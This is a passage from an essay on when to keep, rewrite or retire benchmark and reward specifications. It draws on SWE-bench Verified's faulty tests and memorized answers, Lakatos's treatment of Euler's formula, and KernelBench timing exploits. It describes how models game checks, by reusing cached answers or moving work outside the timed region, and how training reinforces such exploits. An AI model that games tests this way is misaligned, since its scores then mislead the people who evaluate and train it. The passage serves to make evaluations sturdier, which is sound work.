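- **Faulty tests.** Some tests reject correct solutions, so the fault is in I \ S and not in the gap. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers review the problems and published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it audited 138 of the 500 that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.
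- **Leaked answers.** The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the fix submits correct code, so a better test of the code won't reveal the problem.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems most likely to have faulty tests, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. Some of the 362 problems outside the audit may also have faulty tests. The 2024 review was itself meant to fix faulty tests, and it missed at least these 82.

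The faults also make one another worse. If the tests reject a model's correct solutions to all 82 problems, its score can't exceed 83.6%. To score higher, it has to write solutions that happen to match what the tests require, and a model that has memorized the original fix has a clear advantage. At the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization rather than better programming.

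OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September 2026. The maintainers could correct the faulty tests, but they can't remove the answers from models that have already memorized them, so it was reasonable to stop using the benchmark, at least for comparing the strongest models.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. A new specification has few known faults partly because few people have had time to look for them.

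### Revisions that explain and revisions that only exclude

A history can also show whether the author understood each failure. *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, examines the same issue in mathematics through an imaginary class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube fits the formula (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside does not (16 − 24 + 12 = 4).

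The class considers several responses, which have close parallels in the repair of specifications.

- *Surrender* means giving up the formula. The author of a specification could likewise retire it after a single incident.
- *Monster-barring* means redefining "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube doesn't count. An author does something similar by declaring that an exploit is too unrealistic to matter.
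- *Exception-barring* means keeping the formula but excluding the troublesome solids. Banning the empty list and then the list of zeros in the sorting example is a repair of this kind.
- *Lemma-incorporation* means finding the step of the proof that fails and making it a condition of the theorem.

The proof in Lakatos's book starts by removing one face of the solid and stretching the rest out flat. This doesn't work for the hollow cube, because its inner and outer surfaces aren't connected. The theorem should therefore apply only to solids that can be flattened. That condition also excludes a solid shaped like a picture frame, so it doesn't need to be listed as a separate exception. A cube with a smaller cube stuck on top can be flattened, but it still gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It has a ring-shaped face, which breaks a later step of the proof, so the theorem needs another condition.

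Most specifications come without a proof that passing means success, but their writers can still explain why it should. For a KernelBench program, the argument might be that its answers are correct in every timed run, that it calculates them afresh each time, and that the clock covers all the work. Reusing an old answer makes the second claim false, and moving work to the CPU, where the clock doesn't measure it, makes the third false. Banning CPU use would exclude that exploit, but making the clock cover all the work would make the third claim true again.

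A revision that addresses the cause of the failure should also stop exploits nobody had reported when the author wrote it, as the rearrangement requirement does for sorting.

Sometimes an author has to exclude an exploit immediately and look for the explanation later. This is fine if the history marks the incident as unexplained. A rise in unexplained incidents is a better warning than a rise in total incidents, which may only mean that more people are looking.

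### Keeping, rewriting or retiring a specification

The criteria below are rules of thumb drawn from these cases. Nobody has tested them as a set.

| Decision | Evidence in the history | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | A proof covers the whole specification, or held-out attackers with full access fail a number of times chosen in advance; honest solutions still pass, and repaired classes don't return | Sorting specification |
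| Rewrite | The same class keeps returning, unexplained exceptions accumulate, or restoring honest solutions brings old exploits back; the author can say which assumption failed | KernelBench's timing checks |
| Retire | The verifier can't observe what matters, or models already know the answers | Secure-deletion task, SWE-bench Verified |

The decision also depends on what the specification is for. If agents can't see the tests, the hardened Terminal Bench verifiers may be good enough for comparing models, as long as somebody checks a sample of the passing runs. A training reward has to meet a higher standard, because a model may make thousands of attempts and training will reinforce an exploit even if the model finds it only once.

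Before maintainers retire a specification, they should record why and keep the old exploits, which can become the first tests for its replacement.
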